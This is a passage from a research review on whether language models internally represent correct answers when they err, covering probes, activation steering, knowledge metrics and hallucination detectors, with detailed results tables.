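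This control combines right and wrong answers, so it shows what the probe detects in general, not specifically on errors. A replication with separately written analysis code found a similar pattern in eight models, using shorter lists of four pairs and no filler. On errors, the probes identified the right word 47–80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The replication also repeated the control in four of the models. When the noun in the question changed, the probe's output matched the new noun's word 73–87% of the time and the old noun's word 10–13% of the time.

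### Disagreement as a warning

If the probe is often right when the model is wrong, a disagreement between them suggests an error. Ravulapalli and colleagues turned this into a score:

$$c=\begin{cases}+p & \text{if the probe and the model choose the same word}\\ -p & \text{if they choose different words}\end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the probe's confidence in its choice. If the probe is 90% confident in "repair", the score is 0.9 when the model answers "repair" and −0.9 when it answers "paint". A score of −0.9 means the answer is highly suspect. The table shows how much this score improved AUROC over three detectors that use only the model's output probabilities.

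| Detector for comparison | Gain in AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence (gap between its top two logits) | +0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
| Agreement among 16 sampled answers | +0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Entropy | +0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

*Entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer has the same amount. Computing it requires no probe or labelled training examples, and the disagreement score is not clearly better, so entropy may be enough for someone who only wants a warning.

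The score is useful because of its sign. The probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's confidence (+0.003), since a probe can be just as confident when the model is wrong. The score's gain over model confidence varied widely, from +0.269 in Pythia-1.4B to −0.053 in Pythia-410M. A probe's disagreement with the model means little if the probe can't read the pairing.

The detector worked fairly well under new conditions. In six models, a probe trained once and left unchanged still outperformed model confidence when the researchers introduced new words, a new style of filler or a new amount of filler. When they combined two of these changes, the probe did worse than confidence in one model. For comparison, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding hidden states to output-based detectors raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060 on two other tasks.

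### Steering towards the pairing the probe reads

Disagreement also supplies a candidate for the right answer, and Ravulapalli and colleagues used it to steer the model. When the probe and the model chose different words, they changed the residual stream at the end of the question and let the remaining layers run:

$$h' = h+\tfrac12\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\mu_{\text{probe}}-\mu_{\text{model}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{probe}}-\mu_{\text{model}}\rVert}$$

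Each $\mu$ is the average activation for one action word, so the added vector points from the model's choice towards the probe's choice. Its length is half that of the residual stream. The method changes nothing when the two choices agree, and it never uses the true answer.

They tested eight models on a different version of the task, with six pairs and 256 tokens of filler that resembled computer code. Choosing one of the listed words at random would be right 16.7% of the time. The last column of the table shows the results of steering towards the true answer instead of the probe's choice.

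| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Right answers kept | Errors repaired using the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 93% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 79% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 89% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 64% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
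| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 94% | 100% |

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 28.0). Random vectors of the same length corrected only 2–18% of the errors, so the improvement depends on the vector's direction.

Steering also makes right answers wrong when the probe is mistaken. Qwen2.5-1.5B originally got 32 of every 100 prompts right. Steering corrected about 21 errors per 100 prompts but made about 12 right answers wrong. In Qwen2.5-14B, it corrected about six errors per 100 prompts and made about five right answers wrong. When a model is usually right, there are many more right answers that a faulty probe can spoil.

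The last column helps show what limited the repairs in each model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering towards the true answer repaired 94% of the errors, so the main problem was the probe's choice of target. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, steering towards the true answer repaired only 18%, so steering at that layer gave little control over the output.

These results show that the probe's reading is accurate enough to improve the model's choice, and that later layers respond to it. They don't show that the model normally uses the same direction, because the added vector may simply supply an answer.

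The effect was weaker in the re-implementation, which steered at one fixed place in the network instead of selecting a layer for each model. Steering repaired 25–59% of the errors in four Pythia models, but at most 19% in four other small models. In the latter four, even steering towards the true answer repaired only 13–38%, so a better probe would not have helped much. The method would need tuning for each model, and its success with pairings in a prompt doesn't show that it works on facts recalled from memory.

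Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried to repair the error without editing the activations, by restating the probe's pairing in the prompt just before the question. This raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points across six models, while inserting a wrong pairing in the same format lowered it by 9.6 points.

DeepSeek-Coder's gain in accuracy, from 27.9% to 68.7%, is hard to explain because its probe identified the right word only 21% of the time in the test that changed only the question. The two results come from separate runs, and the researchers did not keep the trial-by-trial records of the prompt repair that might explain the difference. The steering results are therefore the better evidence.

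### How readability and repair develop during training

Pythia's developers published snapshots of each model from throughout its training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used these snapshots to find out when probes become able to read the pairings. Probe accuracy rose during training in the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, but stayed near chance in those with 160 and 410 million.

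As training went on, a probe could read the correct pairing behind a larger share of the model's errors. In one set of tests on Pythia-1.4B with six pairs, the probe identified the right word for 75 of 330 errors (23%) after 1,000 training steps and for 225 of 272 (83%) after 143,000 steps. The total number of errors fell only slightly over that period.

The share of errors that steering repaired also rose from the earliest snapshot to the last, from 2% to 67% in Pythia-1.4B and from 16% to 51% in Pythia-6.9B. But at step 8,000, steering lowered Pythia-1.4B's overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%, because it spoiled more right answers than it repaired wrong ones.

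The improvement could come from better probe targets or from a network that responds more strongly to steering. A comparison in Pythia-1.4B, with a steering vector built slightly differently, helps distinguish between these explanations.

| Training step | Errors | Repaired using the true answer | Repaired using the probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 |
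| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 |

At step 1,000, even steering towards the true answer had almost no effect. By step 8,000 it repaired 239 of the 298 errors (80%), so the network had begun to respond to steering. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that totals like these can't fully separate the two explanations, but they do set some limits. The two kinds of steering are identical whenever the probe's choice is right. Steering towards the probe's choice repaired only 56 errors at step 8,000, so the probe must have been wrong on at least $239-56=183$ of the 298, and right on at most 39%. At the end of training, steering towards its choices repaired 64% of the errors. Steering towards a wrong word rarely produces the right one, so the probe was probably right on well over half of them. Better targets probably account for most of this model's gain between those two snapshots.

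Probe accuracy keeps changing in the later stages of training. In OLMo-2-7B, fine-tuning on example responses reduced errors from 194 to 58 in 400 prompts, and probe accuracy rose from 79% to 95%. When a model was instead rewarded for writing correct code, the accuracy of a probe trained at the start fell from 86% to 71%. Probes retrained at each stage fell only to 79%. Developers who use a probe to monitor a model for errors would therefore need to check it, and probably retrain it, whenever they update the model.

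### How a probe can be right on every error when nothing is missing from the scores

If a probe finds the right pairing when a model answers wrongly, that doesn't prove the model had the information and lost it before the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha show this with a small counterexample.

Imagine a model that has to say whether Greg lives in Italy or Peru, each true half the time. Its internal state is a single number, 0 for Italy and 1 for Peru. The model converts this number into a logit for each country and outputs the country with the higher logit.

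| Truth | Internal state | Logit for "Italy" | Logit for "Peru" | Model's answer | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0 | 0 | −2 | Italy | Italy |
| Peru | 1 | 0 | −1 | Italy | Peru |

The model always answers "Italy", so it is wrong whenever the correct answer is Peru. A probe on its internal state gives the correct answer every time, including when the model is wrong. But the logits contain the same information. The logit for "Peru" is −2 when the correct answer is Italy and −1 when it is Peru, so anyone who knows this about the model can tell the correct answer from that logit.

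The error occurs in the final choice. The probability of "Peru" rises from 12% when the truth is Italy to 27% when it is Peru, but it never passes 50%. Adding 1.5 to the logit for "Peru" would correct every error, because the logit would then be −0.5 when the truth is Italy and 0.5 when it is Peru. The probe does better than the model because its training examples set its threshold between the two answers.

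To find out whether information is lost between a model's final state and its logits, researchers need to train a separate decoder on each. The model computes the logits from that state, so they can't contain any information about the correct pairing that the state lacks. If the decoder trained on the state does reliably better, that is evidence of a loss.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on the final snapshot of Pythia-1.4B. On 193 errors, the decoder trained on the final state identified the right word 14.0% of the time, compared with 18.1% for the one trained on the logits. A measure that also accounts for the decoders' confidence showed no clear difference either.

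This is weak evidence that the two contain the same information, because neither decoder worked well and the test could easily have missed a loss. Picking one of the six listed words at random would be right 16.7% of the time. The decoders had only 20 training examples per word, and the test prompts used new wording. The decoders also read the state just before the output, whereas the successful probes in this model read the middle layers.

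Most of these errors were not near misses, since the right word ranked second in only 43 of the 193. But a low rank doesn't show that the correct pairing is lost, because a decoder might recover the right word from the whole pattern of logits.

The detection and repair results hold wherever the fault lies, so the counterexample doesn't undermine them. But it does affect the explanation of what the fault is. In some cases, a better rule for choosing among the logits might correct the answer without access to the middle layers.

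A probe's results also depend on which part of the residual stream it reads. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) studied how three models represent who does what to whom. Probes read these roles almost perfectly from the whole residual stream but failed on the "verbalizable workspace", a part of it that an earlier method had identified with concepts the model can put into words. Yet removing the workspace at an entity's token in Gemma 3 27B specifically damaged binding. A monitor that reads only the workspace could miss the pairing even though the model needs the workspace to bind correctly.

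### Pairings that change, and values the model must work out

The main experiments use artificial lists with one-word answers and fixed pairings. Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried prompts in which a later instruction replaced a pairing or a pairing applied to only part of the text. When Pythia-1.4B answered these prompts incorrectly, the probe's accuracy fell close to chance.

At the end of the prompt, the model may not hold the correct pairing in a form that a probe can find. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examined stories in which objects move between boxes. Even in Llama 3.1 70B, probes found no complete record of the boxes' current contents at the final token. On a similar task, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that a probe could read the starting arrangement 54–87% of the time, but the current one at most 29%.

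A test of six models gave a more positive result. Each model had to follow a variable's value through a short Python program, and the right value never appeared in the prompt. When a model predicted the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one about six to nine times as often as expected from guessing. But as in the counterexample, the model's output scores (logits) also contained this information. The right value was the model's second choice in 29–41% of these errors, and the probe did no better than the logits in any of the six models.

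## When a model misstates a fact from memory, does it hold the right answer internally?

Facts from memory are harder to test than pairings in a prompt, because the model may never have learned the fact and the probe may have learned it from its own training examples. The evidence from models' internal states comes mainly from open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and most of it covers factual errors in general, not only conflations.

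### Why a probe and an answer can disagree

By 2023, several groups had found that probes judged facts slightly more accurately than the models' own answers did, and some compared this to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested that comparison on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In their opening example, a model answers "yes" to "Is Sting a police officer?", while a linear probe on its hidden state favours "no". (Sting sang in a band called the Police, which may explain the error.) They sort such disagreements into three kinds:

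- *Confabulation*: the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- *"Deception"*: the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is confident and right.
- *Heterogeneity*: the model does better on some questions and the probe does better on others.

The probes were more accurate than the answers in all six combinations of model and question set, by 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points. But on two of the three question sets, the probe and the model rarely contradicted each other confidently, and the model was right where the probe was wrong nearly as often as the reverse. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe was 88.6% accurate. A weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so each contained some information that the other lacked.

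Most of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. A system is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The models were often very confident in wrong answers. In those cases the probes gave probabilities nearer to 50%, which sometimes fell on the correct side of it. The probes also benefited from labelled training examples. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two question sets and lost by 1.7 on the third.

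"Deception" was common only on the third set, a collection of true and false claims, where the probes also made many errors. The models' answers there were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably change the results. They kept the word "deception" only to match earlier work. Human deception involves modeling what the other person believes, and they saw no sign that GPT2-XL or GPT-J did this. A confident contradiction between probe and answer would be necessary for a model to "believe" one thing and state another, but it isn't enough to show that the model does so.

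### Ranking the right answer above the wrong ones

A probe that correctly rejects a wrong answer may only be detecting that the model is uncertain. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore set a harder test, in which the right answer to a question must score higher than plausible wrong ones. They measure knowledge of a fact as

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}$$

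This resembles an AUROC computed within a single question. Knowledge is perfect when $K=1$.

The value of $K$ depends on the scorer. An *external* scorer uses only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model marks the answer as correct when prompted to check it. An *internal* scorer can use the model's hidden states, and they used a linear probe. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if an internal scorer gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external one.

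One of their examples is a conflation. They asked Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows four of the candidate answers with their published scores.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Model's own check | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
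| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| **$K$ for these four** | | **1/4** | **1/4** | **4/4** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the two incorrect ones gives four pairs. Ranking the answers by the probability of generating them puts only one pair in the right order, with "Volvo" above "BMW Group". The model's own check also gets only one pair right, "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", since a tie doesn't count. The probe orders all four pairs correctly, but its highest score is below 0.5, so a monitor that flagged every answer scoring below 0.5 would flag all four answers, including the correct ones.

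The full study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, had another model mark them, and added the dataset's answer if it was missing. The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best external scorer in all 12 combinations of model and topic. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent to 0.70 against 0.50. It was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama.

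Of the external scoring methods, asking the model to check a candidate answer worked best every time. This check can therefore recover some of the knowledge missing from the model's answers without access to its hidden states.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet on 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. The figure falls to 7.2% under a stricter count, which also requires that no correct answer appeared in any wording and that the model gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1%.

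These figures measure recognition, because the probe reads the model's hidden state after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. The probe shows that the model responds differently to "Volvo Buses" than to "BMW" when given both names, but not that "Volvo Buses" was anywhere in the model's activations while it was producing "BMW". To test that, researchers have to examine the hidden states before any answer has appeared.

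### Following the right answer through the layers

*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, asked the 32-layer model Llama-2-7B-chat for each fact in several wordings. It focused on facts the model got right in one wording and wrong in another. For instance, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but it continued "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

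Jiang and colleagues then converted the residual stream at the last token of the prompt into a ranking of words at every layer, a technique called the *logit lens*. Comparing two runs on the same fact shows where they diverge.

When the model answered correctly, the right answer's probability usually stayed near zero in the early layers and rose steeply around layer 20. When it answered wrongly, the right answer's probability usually stayed low throughout, as it did for Barrow. For each type of fact, Jiang and colleagues found the layer where the right answer most often ranked first. At that layer, it ranked first in 78% of the correct runs, on average, but in only 31% of the wrong ones. It was among the top five words in 93% of the correct runs and 57% of the wrong ones.

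Most of these errors therefore look like failed recall. In a smaller group, the right answer's score rose in the middle layers about as much as in a correct run, but MLPs near the end of the network then lowered it and raised the wrong word's score. These cases come closest to a model having the right answer internally but not outputting it.

The 31% figure is only a rough guide to how often this happens. Different runs may peak at different layers, so the right answer may have led at some layer in more than 31% of the wrong runs. The logit lens can also miss information that isn't yet in a form the output stage can read. The errors also varied in kind. Of about 200 that Jiang and colleagues sorted by hand, just over half named a wrong entity, and the rest were uncertain replies or irrelevant text.

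### Did the probe learn the fact itself?

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a safeguard, which is to retrain the probe on random labels. Suppose a probe learns to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from a model's hidden states. In the *control task*, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" as an adverb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

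A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The hidden layer hardly improved the result on the real task but made the probe far better at memorising. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised a great deal.

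*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, which returns the label seen in training, or the most common label if the word is new. A control task therefore measures how well a probe can memorise words, which may differ from how easily it can learn the real task.

For factual questions, researchers can keep the test facts out of the probe's training data so that memorizing that data won't help the probe on the test. Gekhman and colleagues removed every training question that also appeared in the test set. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that no one named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Otherwise a probe could learn from a training question that two people are married, then use that fact on a test question about the other spouse.

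They also chose examples that would keep the probe from scoring well just by detecting whether a question was familiar to the model. If they had simply labelled the model's answers as right or wrong, most of the right ones would have come from familiar questions and most of the wrong ones from unfamiliar ones. So they used questions that the model usually answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one that the model gave when they sampled with more randomness.

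These steps make it unlikely that the probe learned the test facts themselves, but it may still use clues in the candidate answers. A record label can be the right answer for many musicians, so some labels are better guesses than others. The probe may also pick up on wording. The right answers in its training data, and those the researchers added to the test, all matched the dataset's wording exactly. The wrong answers came from random samples, which may look less tidy. Two useful checks would be to add wrong names in the same tidy form and to score each candidate without its question.

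A study of logical reasoning shows how much the second check can matter. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) trained a probe to tell valid conclusions from altered ones. Its AUROC was 0.96 when the model had read the premises and 0.82 when it hadn't, so the wording of the conclusion alone accounted for much of the probe's success.

### Information the model contains but doesn't use

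Even if the model has learned the information a probe reads, that information may have little effect on its answer. In Gemma-2-9B, Tiwari and colleagues found little overlap between the features that a truth probe weighted most and those that most affected the answer. Features that ranked high only for the probe mainly affected the probe's reading, which shifted by 24% when they were removed. Removing the features that ranked high for both the probe and the answer shifted the reading by only 5% but flipped more answers.

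When told to answer wrongly, the model initially labelled 40% of statements correctly. Ablating 16 shared features changed 90 of 800 answers, and accuracy fell to 33%. Given these totals, about 74 of the changes must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and only about 16 corrected a wrong answer.

Of the 90 changes, 86 went from "true" to "false", partly because the model had answered "true" to 710 of the 800 statements and had few "false" answers to change. But "true" answers also flipped at a higher rate, 12% compared with 4% for "false" answers. The shared features seem to push the model towards answering "true" whether or not the statement is true, so a feature can control an answer without making it more accurate.

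The probe's direction still matters, since removing it entirely from the residual stream flipped 18% of answers. Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 features by how much each contributed to the probe's reading, which depends on both the feature's activity and its alignment with the probe. Ablating these flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as ablating the 16 most closely aligned features. The probe's weights were a fairly good guide to which features affected answers when combined with the model's activity, but were misleading on their own.

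All of this comes from one layer of one model that was following an instruction to be wrong. A model that misremembers a fact may behave differently. *Inside-Out* has no comparable intervention, so its 40% gap shows that the information can be read from the model's internal states, but not whether the model uses it when it answers.

### Would a better prompt bring the answer out?

Calderon and colleagues, who found with WikiProfile that strong models often fail to recall facts they have stored, suggest another interpretation of hidden knowledge. The model may be able to recall these facts, but only in the right context. The fact is stored under either interpretation, but under this one a better prompt would bring it out without a probe.

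Villuri and colleagues show that a single prompt can be misleading. They gave Qwen3 models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. The smallest model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, though the correct answer to half of them was "no". But the gap between its logits for "yes" and "no" was usually larger when the conclusion was valid, so the logits contained most of what a probe could read.

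| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when choosing "yes" or "no" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the logit gap | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of a probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

As in the small counterexample about Greg, the error was in the final choice. Raising the threshold for "yes" by a single fitted amount increased the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The examples lowered the logit gaps until about half were below zero, but largely kept them in the same order. In the larger models, the probe added almost nothing beyond the logits overall, but it gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 questions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

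These questions supplied all the premises, so they didn't test memory. A misplaced threshold also can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because $K$ compares answers to the same question, and shifting all their scores equally leaves their order unchanged. A different prompt could change the order, however. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question and three external scorers, but their definition requires the probe to beat every possible external scorer. The gap might shrink with more prompts.

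Letting a model reason before it answers can recover facts that repeated sampling without reasoning misses. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, partly on the same four kinds of question as *Inside-Out*. It sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted the question as solved if any answer was right. Every model solved more questions with reasoning on, in some cases nearly twice as many. The advantage often grew with the number of samples, which suggests that reasoning did more than make already likely answers more frequent.

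Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on single answers rose from 45.7% without reasoning to 55.4% on one set of questions, and from 20.6% to 26.2% on another. The rest depended on the content of the reasoning. The researchers extracted a short list of related facts from it and removed statements that gave away the answer. Putting this list in the prompt with reasoning switched off recovered most of the gain.

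That is good evidence that context can bring out a stored fact, though the useful context came from the model's own reasoning. But the final answer was more likely to be wrong when the reasoning contained invented facts. The experiment used different models from *Inside-Out*, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would recover the answers that the probe ranked first but never appeared in 1,000 samples.

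A generic instruction improves recall much less. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added "think step-by-step" to trivia and search questions for four models that already reasoned by default. Recall rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. Preventing the models from reasoning lowered recall by 6.9 points.

Further training can also make stored facts easier to recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded three open models for answering factual questions correctly without reasoning first, then tested them on questions about other facts. On one set of search questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 46%. Before the training, the models had failed to answer some of the test questions correctly in any of 128 samples. Afterwards, they answered 6–13% of these correctly at the first attempt.

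The training included no questions about these facts, so the models had probably stored many of them already, although training may also have made them better at guessing. When the researchers drew 256 samples per question, the original models did nearly as well as the trained ones, so they could already produce many of the answers, but with very low probability. Because training changed the models' weights, the result doesn't show that a better prompt alone would have recovered the same facts.

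## Can a probe flag an answer that contradicts what the model has stored?

A monitor could flag the answer "Eric Clapton" in two ways. An *error predictor* estimates the chance that the answer is wrong from any signal that correlates with wrong answers, such as the question's difficulty or the model's uncertainty. A *contradiction detector* reads from the model that Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, compares this with the question, which excludes anyone associated with them, and reports the mismatch.

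Only a contradiction detector gives evidence that the model held the fact, because an error predictor can score well without reading the fact. The disagreement score for pairings in a prompt works more like a contradiction detector, since it compares the pairing a probe reads with the model's answer. For facts in the weights, all the hidden-state detectors that researchers have tried on Scientist QA are error predictors.

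### Detectors on questions where the model knows the facts

Tong and colleagues compared how well detectors separate a model's wrong choices from its right ones. They used 1,077 Scientist QA questions for which Llama 3.1 8B had been shown to store the relevant facts about both scientists. The table also gives AUROC on the full benchmark, where the model often lacks a relevant fact.

| Detector | What it uses | Facts known | All questions |
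|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer probe | Hidden state at the answer | 0.730 | 0.646 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden state at the answer | 0.671 | 0.657 |
| ICR Probe | Changes in the hidden state between layers | 0.573 | 0.569 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Contradictions between sampled answers | 0.593 | 0.580 |
| SeSE | Structure of the meanings of sampled answers | 0.560 | 0.552 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of sampled answers over different meanings | 0.518 | 0.528 |
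| Two-stage keyword removal | Effect of removing words, plus hidden states | 0.910 | 0.794 |
| MiniCheck, chosen name only | The scientists' profiles | 0.717 | 0.809 |
| MiniCheck, both names | The scientists' profiles | 0.926 | 0.987 |

The three ordinary probes score between 0.573 and 0.730, so even the best one misranks more than a quarter of the pairs of wrong and right answers. The three methods that sample several answers do worse than the two better probes, and semantic entropy scores close to chance. These sampling methods look for disagreement between samples, but most of Llama's errors on these questions are persistent, so the samples tend to agree on the wrong name.

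MiniCheck is a separate model that scores how well a text supports a claim. The better version compares how well the profiles support the chosen name with how well they support the other one. It detects answers that contradict facts someone supplies, not anything Llama has stored. If reliable profiles are available, comparing the answer with them is the obvious choice.

### Removing keywords in two stages

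Two-stage keyword removal builds on the finding that a single keyword can sway the choice between two names. For the Clapton question it works like this:

1. Score both names by their average log-probability per token, and subtract Stewart's score from Clapton's. The result is the margin in favour of the answer the model gave.
2. Divide the prompt into two-word pieces. Blank out each piece in turn and record how the margin changes.
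3. Keep the five largest changes, and delete the piece with the largest one from the prompt.
4. Repeat the procedure on the shortened prompt, still comparing Clapton with Stewart.
5. Give the results of both rounds to a classifier trained on other questions, which estimates whether the original answer was right.

If the label "Warner Bros. Records" produced the wrong answer, deleting it should shift the margin towards Stewart, and the words about the All-Stars should then have the largest effect. If the original answer was right, the deleted words are more likely to be evidence for it, so deleting them should leave the model undecided. In one such case, Llama correctly preferred the biologist Shinya Yamanaka by 1.63. Deleting "and the Canada Gairdner", which refers to an award, reduced the margin to 0.01.

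The classifier also uses hidden states. Of its 127 inputs, 47 describe how the scores respond to the missing words, and the other 80 come from the model's activations as it processes each name as the answer. Tong and colleagues ran several comparisons that help separate the contributions of these two kinds of input. The full detector scored between 0.902 and 0.910 across those runs.

| Version of the detector | AUROC |
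|---|---|
| Margin between the two names, with nothing removed | 0.653 |
| Hidden states for both names, with nothing removed | 0.894 |
| First round of removal only | 0.886 |
| Both rounds, with random words instead of keywords | 0.889 |
| Both rounds, without the rival name | 0.866 |

A probe on the hidden states for both names reaches 0.894 with no words removed, so keyword removal itself adds little for Llama on these questions. Much of the improvement over ordinary probes may come from comparing the chosen name with its rival. *Inside-Out* made a similar comparison, using a probe to rank several candidate answers to the same question. The table can't show how much of the improvement comes from the comparison, because the two kinds of probe also differ in other ways.

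Removal helps more in other conditions. For Qwen2.5-7B, adding its effects on the hidden states raised AUROC from 0.762 to 0.853. When Tong and colleagues trained the classifier on questions about scientists and applied it unchanged to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, adding these effects raised AUROC from 0.854 to 0.896 for Llama and from 0.627 to 0.829 for Qwen. The full detector reached 0.931 for Llama on these new questions, while the three ordinary probes scored between 0.563 and 0.753.

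A probe's high score on factual questions means little if the people in the test questions also appear in its training data. For their main results, Tong and colleagues put all the questions about a given person in either the training set or the test set. When they split the questions at random instead, the score for one version of the middle-layer probe rose from 0.765 to 0.904. The full removal detector's score barely changed, from 0.908 to 0.917.

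Keyword removal is also slow. It needs an average of about 74 altered prompts per question, which took 2.65 seconds on one high-end graphics processor. Using attention to choose which words to try cut the time to 1.68 seconds and left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.906. The method needs the model's token probabilities and activations, so outside users can't run it on most commercial models.

The probe also works best when it is given a plausible rival answer. Scientist QA provides one, but an ordinary question such as "Who wrote this paper?" does not. Without the rival, AUROC fell from 0.902 to 0.866 for Llama and from 0.861 to 0.758 for Qwen. Another model could propose a rival, as in Tong and colleagues' tests on two other benchmarks, but a poorly chosen one might not reveal the competing association.

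### Different errors, different detectors

Tong and colleagues argue that no single detector should work best everywhere, because wrong answers arise in different ways. They sort errors into four types using check questions and six repeated answers. The last three columns of the table show how Llama's errors divide between the types. (A few errors fit none of them. TriviaQA is a collection of trivia questions.)

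| Error type | What happens | Detector that should suit it | Scientist QA, all | Scientist QA, facts known | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model has no clear preference for the true fact | Uncertainty, probes or outside evidence | 43% | 15% | 37% |
| Wrong knowledge | The model confidently prefers a false fact | Outside evidence | 5% | 0% | 48% |
| Context distraction | The model knows the fact, but other clues keep outweighing it | Keyword removal | 35% | 57% | 11% |
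| Unstable inference | The model knows the fact, but its answer varies | Uncertainty or probes | 15% | 26% | 2% |

Some results fit this account. Keyword removal does better on the Scientist QA questions where the model knows the facts, and context distraction accounts for a larger share of the errors on those questions. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems where the errors are of mixed types, combining keyword removal with SelfCheckGPT raised AUROC to 0.821, from 0.783 for SelfCheckGPT alone.

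Other results don't fit. Keyword removal reaches an AUROC of 0.949 on TriviaQA, where context distraction makes up only 11% of the errors, but only 0.747 on GSM8K, where it makes up 47%. The definitions of the error types vary between benchmarks, so such comparisons are weaker evidence either way. A better test would measure each detector separately on each type of error, which the published AUROCs don't do.

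The types are still useful for choosing what to look for. A contradiction detector could help with context distraction and unstable inference, where the model has stored the correct fact, but not with wrong knowledge, where the answer agrees with what the model has stored.

### Errors that look like correct recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ordinary probes have so much trouble with these errors because they mainly detect whether a model is recalling something about the person in the question, not whether the answer is true. In the paper's example, Barack Obama's name often appears with "Chicago", and this association helps a model say correctly that he studied there and incorrectly that he was born there.

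The researchers asked two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, 12,293 questions each about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. To classify a wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error *associated*, because the answer depended heavily on the name. Otherwise they called it *unassociated*. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

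They then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from right answers. These are the results for Llama:

| Detector | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
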